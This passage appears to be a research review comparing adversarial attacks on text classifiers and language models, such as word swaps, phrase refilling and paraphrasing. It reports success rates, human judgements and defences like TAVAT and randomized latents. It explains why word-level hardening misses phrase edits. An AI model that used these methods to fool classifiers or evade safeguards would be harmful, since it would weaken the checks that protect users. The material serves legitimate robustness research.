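On Yelp, the word-level attacks TextFooler and CLARE succeed more than 94% of the time, so replacing phrases can raise the success rate very little. On news, PLAT, which replaces a few well-chosen phrases, beats both by more than 27 percentage points, but it edits slightly more of the text than TextFooler and nearly four times as much as CLARE. StyleAdv, which rewrites the whole text, succeeds less often than PLAT.

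The phrases themselves may not explain PLAT's lead on news. CLARE has to satisfy a similarity threshold and a minimum probability for each word, and PLAT has neither constraint. When Li and colleagues removed the probability threshold, CLARE's success on news rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, matching PLAT's, but its text became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 86.0 to 162.8. Refilling whole phrases may therefore help because it lets an attack drop such constraints and still produce fluent text.

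(CLARE's success on news is 79.1% in its own paper and 68.0% in PLAT's. The two papers attacked different BERT classifiers, and CLARE's used only texts of up to 100 words.)

PLAT's paper tests the effect of phrases directly only on Yelp, where there was little room for improvement. When PLAT used TextFooler's single-word replacements instead, edit distance fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but perplexity rose from 56.8 to 92.8 and the number of new grammar errors from 0.33 to 0.68. This comparison changes the source of the candidates as well as their length, since TextFooler's come from word vectors and PLAT's from a language model. A version of PLAT that let BART refill one word at a time would have shown how much phrases contribute.

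MAYA's grammar scores are also hard to interpret. PLAT's paper reports that MAYA adds four to five errors per text, while MAYA's own paper reports fewer errors after the attack than before, although both used LanguageTool. MAYA's paraphrases in the PLAT paper's examples are missing many capital letters, as in "jupiter's largest moon", and LanguageTool may have counted each missing capital as an error.

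### Labels survive better than meaning

Sixty volunteers judged successful attacks on Yelp reviews, 100 each from PLAT, CLARE and MAYA. They said whether any modification reversed the sentiment of the part it replaced, and whether the changes preserved the meaning.

By this test, PLAT kept the label in 77.1% of cases, MAYA in 53.5% and CLARE in 49.8%. PLAT and CLARE have similar success rates on Yelp by the usual measure, 98.4% and 97.3%. If an attack counts as successful only when it also keeps the label, these rates fall to about 76% for PLAT and 48% for CLARE.

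PLAT preserved the meaning in only 39.8% of cases and CLARE in 33.3%. PLAT's result is as expected, since its design protects only the label. On fluency and grammar, the volunteers rated PLAT and CLARE about equal, and preferred PLAT to MAYA by 45% to 26%.

The question about labels was strict. One review says "I love this place" and then praises the burgers, the owner and the food. CLARE changed "love" to "hate" in the first sentence. A reader might still call the whole review positive, but the sentiment of the modified part has clearly flipped. Chen and colleagues had asked about the sentiment of whole sentences about films, and got a much better result for MAYA. Their judges correctly labelled 84% of the altered sentences and 88% of the originals.

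### Why a defence against word swaps misses phrases

Lei and colleagues also attacked a version of BERT that had been hardened against word-level attacks with TAVAT. During training, TAVAT shifts each word's vector slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, without replacing any words, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The table gives the results on Yelp, before and after.

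| Attack | Success | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5% → 64.2% | 0.11 → 0.23 |
| CLARE | 97.3% → 92.5% | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| MAYA | 97.0% → 98.6% | 0.43 → 0.57 |
| PLAT | 98.4% → 99.2% | 0.17 → 0.28 |

Training of this kind prepares a model for texts in which every word keeps its position and its vector changes only slightly. TextFooler's texts roughly fit that description because it replaces single words with others that have nearby vectors. Refilling a phrase can break both conditions. Replacing "information technology" with "IT" shortens the text by one word and moves every later word up one position. Even if the length stays the same, the new words may have vectors far from those of the old ones.

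Training on actual synonym swaps has the same gap, because no combination of word-for-word swaps yields a text that is one word shorter.

CLARE's result suggests that the distance between vectors matters more than the number of words in an edit. The defence hardly affected CLARE, even though CLARE puts in only one word at a time. Those words come from a language model, and their vectors may be far from those of the original words. CLARE can also insert and merge words. The defence did hinder phrase substitution, since PLAT had to edit about 65% more of each text to succeed.

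A defender can add the missing kinds of edits to the training data. When Li and colleagues added CLARE's altered texts to the news data used to train BERT, CLARE's success rate fell from 79.1% to 61.1%, and the attack had to change nearly twice as many words. *MPAT* (2024) extends this idea to phrases with a defence that parses each training sentence, then paraphrases every phrase and the whole sentence, much as MAYA does for an attack.

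Another option is to make the victim model's scores unreliable. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) adds randomness to the values inside the model, so that the scores vary slightly from query to query. MAYA can normally identify the most harmful paraphrase easily from the scores, but this variation makes them overlap, so it may pick the wrong one. PLAT compares thousands of fillings by their scores, so it should have the same difficulty.

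### Rewriting by language models from 2024 to 2026

Attackers can also train a model to write the altered text. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) fine-tunes a paraphrasing model to do this. Its examples paraphrase a review saying that a film "suffers from unlikable characters" and a sense of its own "quirky hipness". Before fine-tuning, the model produced "an in-your-face sense of quirky hipness", a fair paraphrase. After fine-tuning, one of its outputs said that the characters "might even have an self-conscious hip hop habit". A model that rewrites whole sentences has more ways to fool the classifier, but it can also drift further from the original.

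JevAdvBench contains the most recent comparison of synonym substitution with paraphrasing. Its main target, Jev, is a language model that answers questions about a text by choosing an option, a level or a probability. Another language model, DeepSeek Flash, proposed the edits. It substituted synonyms in one attack and paraphrased one segment of the text in the other by changing the sentence structure. A review by language models then removed every altered text for which the original answer was no longer correct.

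| | Synonym swaps | Paraphrase of one segment |
|---|---|---|
| Queries allowed | 256 | 64 |
| Median queries per successful search | 109 | 18 |
| Texts that kept the correct answer | 69.5% | 92.8% |
| Success before the review | 27.5% | 10.4% |
| Success after the review | 9.1% | 8.0% |

Before the review, synonym swaps looked more than twice as successful as paraphrases. Afterwards the two were almost equal, with a difference well within the margin of error. The paraphrases needed about a sixth as many queries, and far fewer of them changed the correct answer. The query counts leave out the computation used by the model that wrote the edits, which an attacker would also need.

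The question about virtual cards shows the difference in quality. The paraphrase began "Per day, how many disposable virtual cards" and kept the fixed phrase "how many" together. Jev answered both versions correctly with full confidence.

The researchers also sent the texts they had made for Jev to eight open models, without running a new search. Synonym swaps changed between 3.2% and 10.4% of the models' correct answers, and paraphrases between 5.3% and 13.6%. Paraphrases changed more answers on all eight models, though on some by only a fraction of a percentage point. These rates are far below those of MAYA and PLAT on BERT, but this attack was much more restricted, because it could reword only one segment and the researchers counted only texts whose correct answer stayed the same.
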